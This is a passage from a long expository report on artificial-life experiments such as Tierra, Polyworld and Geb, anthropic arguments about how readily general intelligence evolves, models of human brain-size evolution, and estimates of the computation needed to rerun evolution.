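Ray did choose how much processor time a program gets per turn, which is proportional to its length raised to some power p. A copy takes roughly ten steps per instruction, so a program's rate of reproduction is proportional to its length raised to the power p − 1. If every program gets the same time (p = 0), halving a program's length doubles its rate. If p is 1, length makes no difference, and if p is 2, doubling the length doubles the rate. The setting had a large effect:

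| Time per turn | What evolved |
|---|---|
| Favours short programs | Shrinking genomes and many small parasites |
| Neutral | Lengths near 80 for a long time, then a sudden move to 400–800 |
| Favours long programs | Growth, usually to the upper hundreds, and in one run beyond 23,000 |

According to *Messenger*, a University of Delaware publication, the smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Its shorter length explains only a 3.6-fold speedup, so it presumably also copied itself more efficiently.

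Two of Ray's populations died out soon after their dominant programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray suggests that the mutation rate, which he had not lowered, was too high for genomes of that length. He generally allowed one copying error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions. At that rate, an 80-instruction program copies itself perfectly at least 92 per cent of the time, while a 1,000-instruction program does so between 37 and 67 per cent of the time.

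In all the adaptations Ray reports, programs copied themselves faster, used other programs' copying code, or stopped others from using theirs. Tierra's rules, unlike Avida's, did not reward programs for computing anything unrelated to copying. Ray quotes the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices which set their own criteria would not be useful for our purposes.

### Polyworld's energy rules

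*Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (Yaeger, 1994) describes Polyworld, a flat world of simulated animals. Each animal has a neural network that receives its view of the world as a strip of coloured pixels and controls seven behaviours, including eating, mating, fighting and moving. Genes determine the animal's size and strength and the layout of its brain. Two animals reproduce when they overlap and both try to mate. Every action uses energy, and so does every neuron and connection. Animals get energy by eating, and they become food when they die.

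Polyworld used a fitness function at first. Many starting populations couldn't sustain themselves, so the program bred replacements from animals that scored well for eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy to spare. It stopped breeding replacements once the animals reproduced enough on their own to sustain the population. Yaeger counted runs that never reached this point as unsuccessful and described behaviour only from the others.

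For a while, Yaeger's Polyworld simulation produced only "indolent cannibals". They hardly moved, and they mated with, killed and ate each other. On his web page *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger explains that parents spent no energy on their offspring, while each newborn came with a good supply of it. No line of the program refers to cannibalism, but this rule made it a net source of energy. Suppose a newborn starts with 100 units, and its parents use 10 to mate and 5 to kill and eat it. The parents then gain 85 units per child. If they have to supply the newborn's 100 units themselves, they lose 15.

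When Yaeger made parents supply their newborns' energy, cannibalism appeared only occasionally, mostly in the corners of the world. But in a separate test he stopped dead animals from leaving food, and cannibals still evolved. He concluded that the main benefit of staying put was ready access to mates, not food. Both results make sense if newborns could live and breed on their free energy without eating other animals, although Yaeger doesn't test this explanation.

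Later populations ran around the edge of the world, where they met mates and food, or turned rapidly on the spot to avoid falling off. Neither strategy required eyesight. In the last simulation Yaeger reports, animals sought out food and followed each other. He never saw these behaviours with Polyworld's original brain encoding, which connected every neuron to every other. That gives the rival view some support, but he was also changing the rest of the program throughout this period, so the encoding may not have been the only cause.

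### Selection, drift and complex brains

Complexity can rise even if selection doesn't favour it, because when life starts out simple, random change can make some of it more complex but can hardly make it simpler. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns, 2011) describes a way to separate the two causes in Polyworld. The researchers ran the simulation normally and recorded the time of every birth and death. They then ran it again from the same start, with births and deaths at the same times, but chose the parents and the agents that died at random. The second run had the same population size and comparable mutation, but no selection.

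They measured neural complexity as

C = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | the other neurons),

where H(X) is the information in the activity of the whole network, and each term in the sum is the information in one neuron that the others don't reveal. Take four neurons that are each on or off at random. If all four are independent, C is 0 bits. If all four fire in unison, C is 1 bit. If they form two pairs, with each pair in unison but independent of the other, C is 2 bits. The measure is therefore highest for networks that combine cooperation with specialisation.

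In ten pairs of runs, each lasting about 400 generations, selection raised complexity significantly faster than drift for the first 4,000 of 30,000 time steps. The starting animals could not sustain their numbers, so they had to improve or die out. Complexity in the selected populations then levelled off. The drifting populations overtook them at around step 7,000 and were significantly more complex from about step 8,000 to the end. The researchers attribute this to evolution having found a brain that was good enough for this simple world, so that most changes to the brain were harmful.

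Yaeger and colleagues also tried using complexity as an explicit fitness function. In these preliminary experiments, average complexity reached about 0.9, compared with 0.275 under natural selection and 0.33 under drift. But the animals spun around in a stereotyped way that would have been of little use in the ordinary world, so complexity was the wrong target for evolving intelligence.

### Measuring whether evolution has stopped

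Open-ended evolution keeps producing new adaptations. To test for it, an experimenter has to distinguish useful novelty from random change. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) does this by measuring how long each innovation lasts.

They first choose a component to follow, such as a genotype. Its activity goes up by one for every time step it exists. If the genotypes now alive have existed for 5, 20 and 200 steps, diversity is 3, total activity is 225 and mean activity is 75. A useless genotype may last a while by luck, so they run a neutral control, called a shadow, to measure how long genotypes can last by chance. The shadow copies the timing of births and deaths from the real run but picks the parents at random, much like the second run in Polyworld. If genotypes in the shadow last up to 100 steps, only the third genotype counts as an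 adaptation. New activity comes from genotypes that have just passed this threshold.

Their three classes depend on how these numbers behave over a long run:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no adaptation | Bounded | Zero | Zero | The neutral shadow |
| 2, bounded adaptation | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo |
| 3, unbounded adaptation | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

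Echo is John Holland's simulated ecosystem, whose agents fight, trade and mate. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems and in the Biosphere* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) had found a similar contrast, with diversity and total activity rising strongly in the fossil record but not in two other artificial systems.

Alastair Channon's Geb was the first artificial system to pass the ALife test. Its organisms have evolving neural networks and can move, turn, mate and kill. *Passing the ALife test* (2001) reports that the statistics put Geb in the unbounded class, and says the most prudent next step is to look for weaknesses in the test. Channon's main criticism was that the shadow run's population drifts further and further from the real one, so it no longer shows how the real population's genes would have fared by luck alone. One remedy is to reset the shadow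 to the real population at intervals. In *Improving and still passing the ALife test*, Channon changed the correction to apply to each component separately, and Geb still passed.

Other objections apply to the revised test too. No finite run can prove that growth is unbounded, and a world with a fixed number of places cannot hold more genotypes than places. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge that the result can also depend on the choice of component. Their comparison with nature is uneven, because they counted genotypes in Echo but taxonomic families in the fossil record. They also used no shadow for the fossils, assuming that any family successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted.

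The statistics measure whether new components keep appearing and lasting, not whether organisms become more complex or capable, so Geb's result is no evidence that Geb was on the way to intelligence. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have no full consensus on what to measure, and requires only that a system keep generating novel structures or behaviours, which need not be increasingly complex.

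### Why these worlds settle

Worlds like Tierra and Polyworld may settle because their inhabitants have too few ways to interact, the world has no room for new niches, the computer is too small, or the run is too short. No experiment has compared all four explanations in one system, but several results are relevant.

Some runs were certainly too short. Tierra's programs stayed near 80 instructions for as long as 1.44 billion executed instructions before they suddenly grew, and in three of the ten Polyworld runs, complexity rose again after step 20,000. Anyone who had stopped earlier would have thought evolution was over. Ray's longest run, of 2.86 billion instructions, covered roughly 9,000 generations and would have taken about two days at the speed he gives for his larger computers. However, a move from one plateau to another does not show that a system will keep improving.

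Interactions help preserve variety. Ray switched off mutation and let programs of 20 different lengths compete, and only the eight shortest survived. When he added one kind of parasite, 16 kinds were left after a similar time, including the parasite. But this experiment started with variety, so it doesn't show that interactions would create any. Echo suggests that interactions aren't enough, since its agents could fight, trade and mate, but its evolution was still bounded. However, the Echo runs took place at a single site, so a lack of space may have been the problem.

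The evidence on niches is mostly indirect. In an early Polyworld without barriers, a single species that ran straight ahead, always trying to eat and mate, took over the world. Yaeger and colleagues expected richer surroundings and more niches to produce more complex brains, but had not tested this. The closest test is Enhanced POET's richer terrain encoding, but that result may not carry over to a world without a fitness function.

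Computing power is the hardest explanation to isolate, because a faster computer allows larger worlds, bigger brains and longer runs all at once. For Polyworld, the experiment with complexity as a fitness function rules out one version of this explanation, that complexity plateaued at the most the genome could encode or the computer could simulate. With the same limits on brain structure, complexity reached three times its usual level. Under the ordinary rules, selection didn't favour more complexity. The experiment doesn't show whether those more complex brains could have supported any behaviour more useful than spinning.

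To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to vary one proposed cause at a time and see whether the plateau moves. *Genesis* (2026) presents a platform for finding out which parts of a world keep evolution going when fitness is completely removed, and claims that no earlier work had done this empirically. Whether that is true depends on what "completely" means, since Tierra had no score either. A companion paper, *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026), removed components one by one and identified two as necessary, both of which the designers had built in.

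### Replicators from random programs

Ray wrote the first self-copying program himself, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) showed in *Computational Life* that one can arise from random code. They started with a population of random programs and ran them in pairs, so that each could overwrite parts of the other. In runs using the programming language Forth, a one-byte replicator soon gave rise to one that copied whole programs. On a two-dimensional grid, one replicator took over the entire space, and the population later split into different kinds. Several slightly different replicators were still competing after 20,000 steps.

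The researchers did not reward copying in these runs, but they did choose the programming language. Replicators arose faster and more reliably in Forth than in the other language they compared it with, probably because a Forth replicator is simpler.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) placed random programs on a grid divided into niches, each with its own polynomial to compute. The system never copied programs itself, but it let those that computed their niche's polynomial interact more often. Over a million rounds, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve the tasks. As in Avida, the experimenters chose which tasks to reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that evolution can invent its own means of reproduction, but it doesn't suggest that useful abilities appear without being rewarded.

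*TerraLingua* (2026) populates its world with language-model agents and gives them no objectives. But their models have learned from human writing, which is full of human goals, so new behaviour among the agents may come as much from that training as from the world they live in.

### Letting a model choose the world

In all these experiments, people wrote the world and then watched what happened. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar et al., 2024) introduced ASAL, a system that automates the choice of world. ASAL searches through possible simulations and evaluates them with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. The model turns each image of a simulation into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. To find open-ended worlds, ASAL looks for simulations whose images keep producing lists unlike the earlier ones, on the assumption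 that people would find such worlds persistently interesting. It discovered unfamiliar flocking patterns, new cell-like forms in a system called Lenia, and cellular automata that are open-ended like Conway's Game of Life.

An extension, *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), adds a second model to propose targets. Starting from "an extraterrestrial life", this model suggests a new description in each round, and the system searches for a simulation that matches it. The results jumped between very different forms, which the researchers note may be desirable for generating novelty but could prevent a series of connected stages. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) ranks Lenia's patterns against each other on several measures that its designers call intrinsic fitness objectives. It produced a diverse population, but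 people again chose the objectives used to score the patterns.

ASAL's search also needs a fitness function, which scores whole worlds by how they look. A world whose inhabitants became better at solving problems without looking any different would score badly, but one that kept producing new swirls could score well.

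## What natural history shows about environments that produce general intelligence

Like the programs in Tierra, life on Earth evolved without a designer scoring it, and it produced general intelligence at least once. Nobody arranged the planet for that purpose, which suggests that a suitable training environment for evolving general intelligence need not take any insight to design.

### The argument from existence

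Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, trace this reasoning to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft. Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, so people can probably produce it too, before long.

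The argument has two versions. The first is that designs for intelligence can't be extremely hard to find, since evolution found one blindly, so engineers will probably find one by some method. The second is that engineers could rerun evolution on fast computers, although Shulman and Bostrom estimate that doing this straightforwardly would take far more computing power than anyone will have soon. Both versions assume that the evolution of human intelligence wasn't a freak event.

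The assumption matters just as much for the choice of environment. General intelligence evolved on Earth without a designer, but this doesn't show that an environment chosen without insight is likely to work. Similarly, a lottery winner needs no skill, but most tickets still lose. To estimate the odds, we'd need to know how many other environments would have worked too.

### Why "reproduce" is not a goal

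Fitness in nature is implicit. Biologists measure it afterwards by counting an organism's surviving offspring. The count measures what selection did, but doesn't describe what an organism should be like. This complicates the claim people sometimes make that a very simple fitness function, "reproduce", was enough to produce human beings.

Some bacteria make a toxin along with an antidote that protects them from it. Making the toxin is an advantage when neighbouring bacteria lack the antidote. Once all the neighbours have the antidote, the toxin kills none of them, and bacteria that stop making it save energy and grow faster. After the toxin is gone, making the antidote wastes energy too. A biologist would measure fitness the same way throughout, but selection first favours the toxin and then favours losing it because the environment, which includes the other bacteria, has changed.

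Selection for reproduction does not generally favour intelligence either. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, points out that "most organisms are brainless but thriving". Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 4–6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells alive today, compared with fewer than 10^10 people. If reproduction were the goal, bacteria would be a far better solution than people. Brains use energy and delay maturity, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Tierra's programs were also selected for reproduction, and in some runs this made them shorter and simpler.

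So, as in Avida, most of the specification is in the environment. It has to make the benefits of intelligence outweigh its drawbacks, and perhaps few environments do.

### Ngo's two hypotheses

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out two hypotheses about how common environments that produce general intelligence are. The easy paths hypothesis is that many environments lead readily to general intelligence, and that generally intelligent agents do much better in them than other agents. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among complicated ones made up of many separate tasks. Ngo was writing about neural networks trained with gradients, but his argument also applies to selection, which likewise depends on small improvements.

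An environment can fail to produce general intelligence in two ways. A specialist may score as well as a generally intelligent agent, so the score does not specifically reward general intelligence. Or a generally intelligent agent would score highest, but a series of small improvements leads to specialists and stops before reaching general intelligence. The hard paths hypothesis could therefore be true even if general intelligence would earn the top score in almost every environment.

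Ngo's main evidence is the history of games. Researchers once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Programs now beat people at chess, Go and StarCraft, and training on these games has produced agents that are good at the game and nothing else. The record shows that experts have been bad at guessing which tasks require general intelligence. It is weaker evidence about environments in general, because a board game is a very small part of what an animal has to deal with. (Ngo himself said that GPT-3, a language model released that year, made the environment seem less important than he had thought.)

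One critic objected that environments weren't what held the field back. A lack of good simulators hadn't stopped anyone from mastering Go, and plenty of existing tasks remained unsolved. Ngo replied that progress on existing tasks was irrelevant, and that environments would be the obstacle if researchers with algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power still wouldn't know what to train on to get close to general intelligence. Other critics took the rival view that the difficulty lies in the learning algorithm. They expected a better one to become generally intelligent on the same data that had produced only a narrow system before.

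Ngo also lists features of human ancestors and their surroundings that may have mattered:

- large groups, coordinated hunting, and the need to notice when others broke the rules
- sexual selection, including the risk of infidelity
- a long childhood, close ties to parents, and the benefits of teaching
- the energy in cooked meat
- dexterous fingers, a versatile voice and sharp senses.

The list doesn't show how many of the listed features were necessary for general intelligence. If all of them were required at once, a designer would have a great deal to get right. Suppose there are ten features and each occurs independently in one lineage out of five. All ten would occur together in about one lineage in 10 million. If any three were enough, about one lineage in three would have enough of them. Real features aren't independent, since animals that live in groups have more opportunity to teach,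 but the two estimates differ so much that the list alone can't support either hypothesis.

Ngo proposes a thought experiment in which an animal species is given as many neurons as a human has, without making its brain larger or heavier or increasing the energy it uses. The animal's body stays the same, and only the organisation and contents of its brain evolve for a hundred million years or so. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should reach it under these conditions.

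Ngo expects that most animals would not reach advanced mathematics or scientific laws. Some are too solitary to gain much from communication, and no other social species has a rudimentary language, which suggests that language isn't very useful to them. Some can't handle complex tools. Others might soon become so good at exploiting their prey that more intelligence would gain them nothing. These are reasonable guesses, but nobody can run the experiment, so the thought experiment is mostly useful for separating the resources a large brain requires from whether an environment rewards using it.

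### Why our own existence is weak evidence

The fact that Earth, the only planet we know well, produced general intelligence is not a good answer to Ngo, because we could only have evolved on a planet that did.

Suppose there are 100 billion planets with life. If intelligence is easy to evolve and one planet in ten produces observers, there are 10 billion planets with observers. If it is hard and only one in a billion does, there are 100. In both cases, all observers find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, because the planets where it didn't evolve have no observers. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

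If an outsider had picked one planet at random before anything evolved there, later finding observers on it would be overwhelming evidence for the easy case, because that outcome is 100 million times as likely in the easy case as in the hard one. The existence of observers on Earth is not evidence of this kind, because nobody picked Earth in advance.

Philosophers disagree about how to allow for the effect. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all observers of your kind. Since every observer lives on a successful planet in both cases, your existence is no evidence about which case is true.

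Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist in your situation. The easy case has 100 million times as many successful planets. If each has a similar population and you started with even odds, you should now favour the easy case by 100 million to one, as the outsider would.

SIA is hard to accept for other reasons. If biologists found evidence that favoured the hard case by a million to one, someone who relied on SIA would still favour the easy case by a hundred to one. Shulman and Bostrom also note that, under SIA, anyone who gives any chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it. SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible case, though, because if intelligence evolved quickly almost everywhere, few observers would find themselves on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no sign of anyone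 else.

### What clever animals add

The selection effect guarantees that observers find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in other lineages, such as octopuses. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look at convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same ability. Suppose echolocation evolves either on every planet like ours or on one in a hundred. Since people could exist without echolocating animals, finding echolocation on Earth favours the first possibility by 100 to 1, even under the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

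The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. The lineage of crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror. One review ranks them with the great apes.

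Learning has been an advantage on sea floors, in forests and on grasslands, for animals with very different bodies. This supports the easy paths hypothesis up to roughly the level of a crow. Apes add less evidence than one might expect, because humans and chimpanzees shared the same ancestors until about six million years ago. Most of what made apes clever therefore happened in our own line of descent, where the selection effect applies.

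Slides by Shulman give three explanations that fit these facts. Human-level intelligence may be easy to evolve. It may take one very improbable step beyond the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus. Or the worm-like ancestor may already have had a rare, easily extended kind of nervous system, which all of its clever descendants inherited.

The eye shows how such an inheritance could go unnoticed. Eyes evolved in many lineages and have very different structures, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, inherited from a common ancestor. A crow's brain could also be a dead end, much as a chess program plays brilliantly but can't be extended to other tasks.

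The lack of a second species with human-level intelligence is not strong evidence that the last step to it is improbable. Humans took over the niche of dominant tool-user and drove many species to extinction, and no other hominins survive. If the first species to reach that level usually prevents a second, most observers will see no other such species on their planet, however easy the step was.

If the luck was in having the right ancestral nervous system, the evidence from natural history would support the rival view. The designer would have to put the right kind of neuron or brain plan in the genome, and no change to the training environment would make up for a bad one.

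### What the timing suggests

Shulman and Bostrom also consider when intelligence appeared. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about four billion years to evolve on Earth, close to the whole period in which the planet can support life. If intelligence usually took far less time, it would be surprising for Earth's first civilisation to appear so late. If it usually took far longer, it would still appear late on the few planets where it evolved in time. The date is therefore evidence against intelligence being very easy to evolve.

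It also counts against a long series of lucky accidents. Call a step hard if its expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable period. If n hard steps have to happen in order, the chance of completing them by time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed before time T, the share that have finished by time t is then (t/T)^n. On one estimate of how long Earth will stay habitable, about four fifths of the period had passed when humans appeared:

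| Hard steps | Successful planets that finish this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 per cent |
| 7 | 21 per cent |
| 20 | 1 per cent |

If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, about a fifth of the planets where it evolves would have it as early as Earth did, so Earth's timing would be unremarkable. With twenty steps, Earth's timing would be unusual, and the timing practically rules out hundreds of steps.

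The timing of evolutionary steps is weak evidence of how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people who each have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Among those who succeed, a lock that would normally take ten hours and one that would normally take a million years both take 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average. This is because anyone who spent longer on a lock ran out of time.

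On planets where intelligence evolves, hard steps also tend to be spread out over the available time. If there were seven, the average gap on Earth would be almost 700 million years, so two are very unlikely to have fallen within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This fits the view that evolution needed at most one hard step to get from apes to humans.

All these results depend on a simple model in which each step has a constant chance of happening once the previous one is complete. We also can't use the model to detect early dead ends. Suppose the first nervous system to evolve usually takes over every niche, and most kinds can't be developed any further. Planets with the wrong kind would never produce observers, and the steps on the remaining planets would have dates that look the same as Earth's. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports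 the argument from existence, while SSA gives a mixed picture and perhaps moderate support.

### Modelling the growth of the human brain

To choose which features of the environment to copy, a designer needs to know why intelligence evolved, not just how often. The human brain tripled in size over about four million years, and the main candidate explanations are ecological challenges, such as finding food; social challenges, such as cooperating with or outwitting others; and culture.

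González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a model that predicts brain and body size in kilograms. A simulated female divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses energy, at a rate estimated from real data, to learn and remember skills. She gets more energy by using those skills on four kinds of challenge. Evolution adjusts how much energy goes to each tissue at each age. The researchers tried all the mixtures of challenges to see which gave adult brains and bodies closest in size to those of real women.

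| Challenge | Share in the best fit | Effect of a larger share on brain size |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological, such as foraging alone | 60 per cent | Raises it |
| Cooperative, such as foraging with a partner | 30 per cent | Lowers it |
| Competition between individuals | 0 | Raises or lowers it, and shrinks the body |
| Competition between groups | 10 per cent | Usually lowers it, and shrinks the body more |

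With the best mixture of challenges, the model predicts a brain of 1.28 kg, compared with an observed average of 1.31 kg. A challenge's percentage in the mixture doesn't measure how much it contributes to brain size. Cooperation makes up 30 per cent of the challenges, but in the model it reduces brain size, because individuals can rely on a partner's skills and put less energy into their own. Competition could start arms races in brain size, but these didn't produce stable brains and bodies of human size. When rivals became too clever, getting energy was so difficult that growing a large brain was no longer worthwhile, and brain size cycled or collapsed.

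That counts against some of the social features on Ngo's list, and against the idea that clever opponents are enough to raise intelligence. But human-sized brains also required that learning more stay useful even for individuals who already know a lot. The researchers suggest that culture could make this possible, since a skilled person can keep learning from what others have discovered. If they are right, teaching should stay on Ngo's list.

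### Criticism of the model

McElreath praises the method because the model makes precise predictions that can fail, whereas earlier studies mostly looked for correlations. But he points out that the model contains no cultural dynamics, so the link to culture is speculation. Some of its predictions also depend on details such as how skill translates into reproductive success, and its results have no clear bearing on intelligence in other species.

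*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025), a later review co-written by one of the model's creators, explains how the percentages were obtained. The four shares add up to 100 per cent, so three of them can vary freely, and the researchers chose them to match only two measurements, adult brain size and adult body size. A close match is therefore weaker evidence for the model than it sounds. The model also gets the timing of childhood and adolescence mostly right, but its creators had adjusted several other parameters by hand to fit human growth.

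The model fits the fossils less well. Its Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* reach their full brain size much earlier than the fossil record indicates. On the way to *Homo habilis*, brain size swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g, which is unlikely, according to the review. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the answer from this single model relatively uncertain and want other models tested against the same data.

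González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, had already reworked the model to follow evolution over time. He found that selection acted directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility, and not on brain size. Under the right ecological and learning conditions, mutations that enlarged the brain also tended to increase the number of follicles, so larger brains evolved as a by-product.

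This result follows partly from the model's assumptions that survival is constant and that fertility depends directly on follicles alone. Many people would still say that selection favours the brain if its skills bring in the energy that supports reproduction. A more useful finding for a designer is that the same conditions produce human-sized brains in the model when the ancestors are large-bodied, but may cause brain size to collapse when they are small-bodied. Even an exact copy of the human environment might therefore fail if the starting population is unsuitable.

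Other approaches haven't settled the matter. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) modelled learning directly and gave culture the main role, with larger groups as one of its consequences. Comparisons between living species are sensitive to the choice of data. *Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019) tested every combination of six common explanations for primate brain size and found that the apparent cause depended on which ones were included. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O’Hara, 2021) found that diet mattered consistently in primates, with some support for social life as well. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) found strong effects of foraging and chick development in 1,886 bird species, while the social effects were the opposite of what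 the social hypothesis predicts.

### Why brain size is an imperfect stand-in

Even a perfect explanation of brain size might not explain general intelligence. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's. Neanderthal women had larger brains than modern women, at about 1.44 kg against 1.31 kg, although modern women's brains are larger relative to body size. Human brains seem to have shrunk somewhat in the last 10,000 years, when people invented writing and mathematics. In the Polyworld simulation, selecting for complex brains produced animals that spun around.

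Total brain size also hides differences between regions. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* used population density as a rough measure of social challenges, and daily travel distance as a measure of foraging challenges. Both had a similar influence on the size of the frontal pole, a region involved in planning and control. Population density had much less influence on the size of the whole brain. A study of total brain size could therefore miss a social influence on the regions that matter most for reasoning.

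The model by González-Forero and Gardner defines ability even more narrowly. It treats skill as the amount of stored information that helps an individual get energy, and puts the adult total at 3.92 terabytes, compared with a rough estimate of 600 terabytes for the capacity of the human neocortex. It doesn't represent the ability to solve unfamiliar kinds of problems. People can do advanced mathematics even though their ancestors never gained food or offspring from it, and a model of foraging skill can't show which environment made that possible.

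## Estimates and proposals for evolving general intelligence in computers

Since nobody knows which features of our ancestors' surroundings mattered for the evolution of intelligence, one could in principle simulate all of them and let intelligence evolve by selection. Researchers have estimated how much computation this would take, but their estimates mostly cover the animals' brains because the computation needed to simulate the surrounding world is much harder to estimate.

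### Counting the operations in animal brains

The usual method multiplies the number of nervous systems alive at one time by the arithmetic operations per second needed to simulate each one, then by the number of seconds since nervous systems appeared.

Shulman and Bostrom start with 10^19 insects and give each one 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. They multiply the total by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. Treating groups of neurons as single units could reduce the simple model's operations by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Dividing each neuron into many compartments could increase the realistic model's operations by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The estimates therefore range from about 1 to about 10^10 operations per neuron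 per simulated second.

One estimate is that fitting a billion years of evolution into one year would need a computer capable of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The inputs to the estimate give the upper figure, but the lower one should be 10^25 × 1 × 10^9, or 10^34. The fastest computer at the time ran at 10^16 operations per second. Ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, and at that rate even 10^34 was 120 years away.

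These figures are in operations per second, and a year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the whole run would take between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 operations.

The best-known total comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on when people will be able to afford to train an AI system with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The method treats computation as a key bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's summary. Cotra compares six biological yardsticks, or anchors, and the largest is the computation performed by all animal brains during evolution. Her calculation, quoted in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022), assumes that 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm, which performs about 10^4 operations per second. Together they perform 10^25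 operations per second, which adds up to 10^41 operations over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons.

The choice of worms is understandable because nematodes perform slightly more operations per second than today's 7 billion people, who perform about 7 × 10^24 by her estimate, and because there were no people for most of the period.

Cotra's total is close to the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, but partly by coincidence, because two differences between the estimates roughly cancel. She counts about 30 times fewer neurons than they do, since the best-studied nematode has 302, and allows each neuron about 30 times as many operations as their least computationally demanding model does.

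Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations, so 10^41 is a billion billion times as much. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, the computation available for training has been growing about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, reaching 10^41 would take 32 years from 2020. But part of the growth comes from companies spending more each year, and they can't keep multiplying their budgets for three decades.

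### What the totals leave out

| Item | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Brains | Included | Included |
| Bodies | Left out | Left out |
| Land, water, weather, plants | Left out | Left out |
| Worlds where intelligence fails to evolve | Left out | Left out |
| Total operations | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | 10^41 |

Sempere objects that the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment. An animal's neurons respond to what it senses, so a simulation has to compute what there is to sense, just as a program that learns Go needs a board. Cotra considered this and expected, though she wasn't certain, that the environment would need less computation than the brains, partly because video games and the programs that learn to play them use similar amounts.

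*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collected several estimates of this kind. The table combines three of them with two from a discussion of Sempere's post. Each row gives the number of operations needed to run the environment for 10^16 seconds.

| Environment | Operations |
|---|---|
| One Minecraft world on a home computer | 5 × 10^27 |
| The atmosphere, on a supercomputer for climate research | 4 × 10^29 |
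| A powerful graphics card for every 10-metre square of the Earth | 5 × 10^40 |
| A weaker graphics card for every nematode | 10^48 |
| Every atom, at one operation per second | 10^60 |

The first two rows are negligible compared with 10^41, and the third adds another 50%. The fourth is so large that the brains would barely affect the total. The last is much too low even if its assumptions are accepted, because simulations of molecules normally advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second.

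Which row applies depends on how much detail evolution needs in its environment. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the coarsest world that could produce intelligence. They gave up when they realised that any answer would rest on speculation about what evolution could have managed with, rather than on what actually happened. So we can't estimate how much computation the environment needs without also working out how to specify it.

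Ege Erdil tried to avoid the problem by starting from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which limits how much computation a given amount of energy allows. After allowing for the inefficiency of physical systems and for energy that played no part in evolution, he arrived at 10^45 operations. (Astral Codex Ten gives this figure for Cotra's anchor, but the passage that Sempere quotes gives 10^41.) Ahuja and Schmidt redid the calculation with the efficiency of the human body and got 2 × 10^40, which they propose as an upper bound.

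The estimate is an upper bound only on the information that living things processed. Simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge. For example, household power can boil a kettle of water in a few minutes, but no computer could simulate all the water's molecules on the same supply.

### Why repeating evolution might cost less

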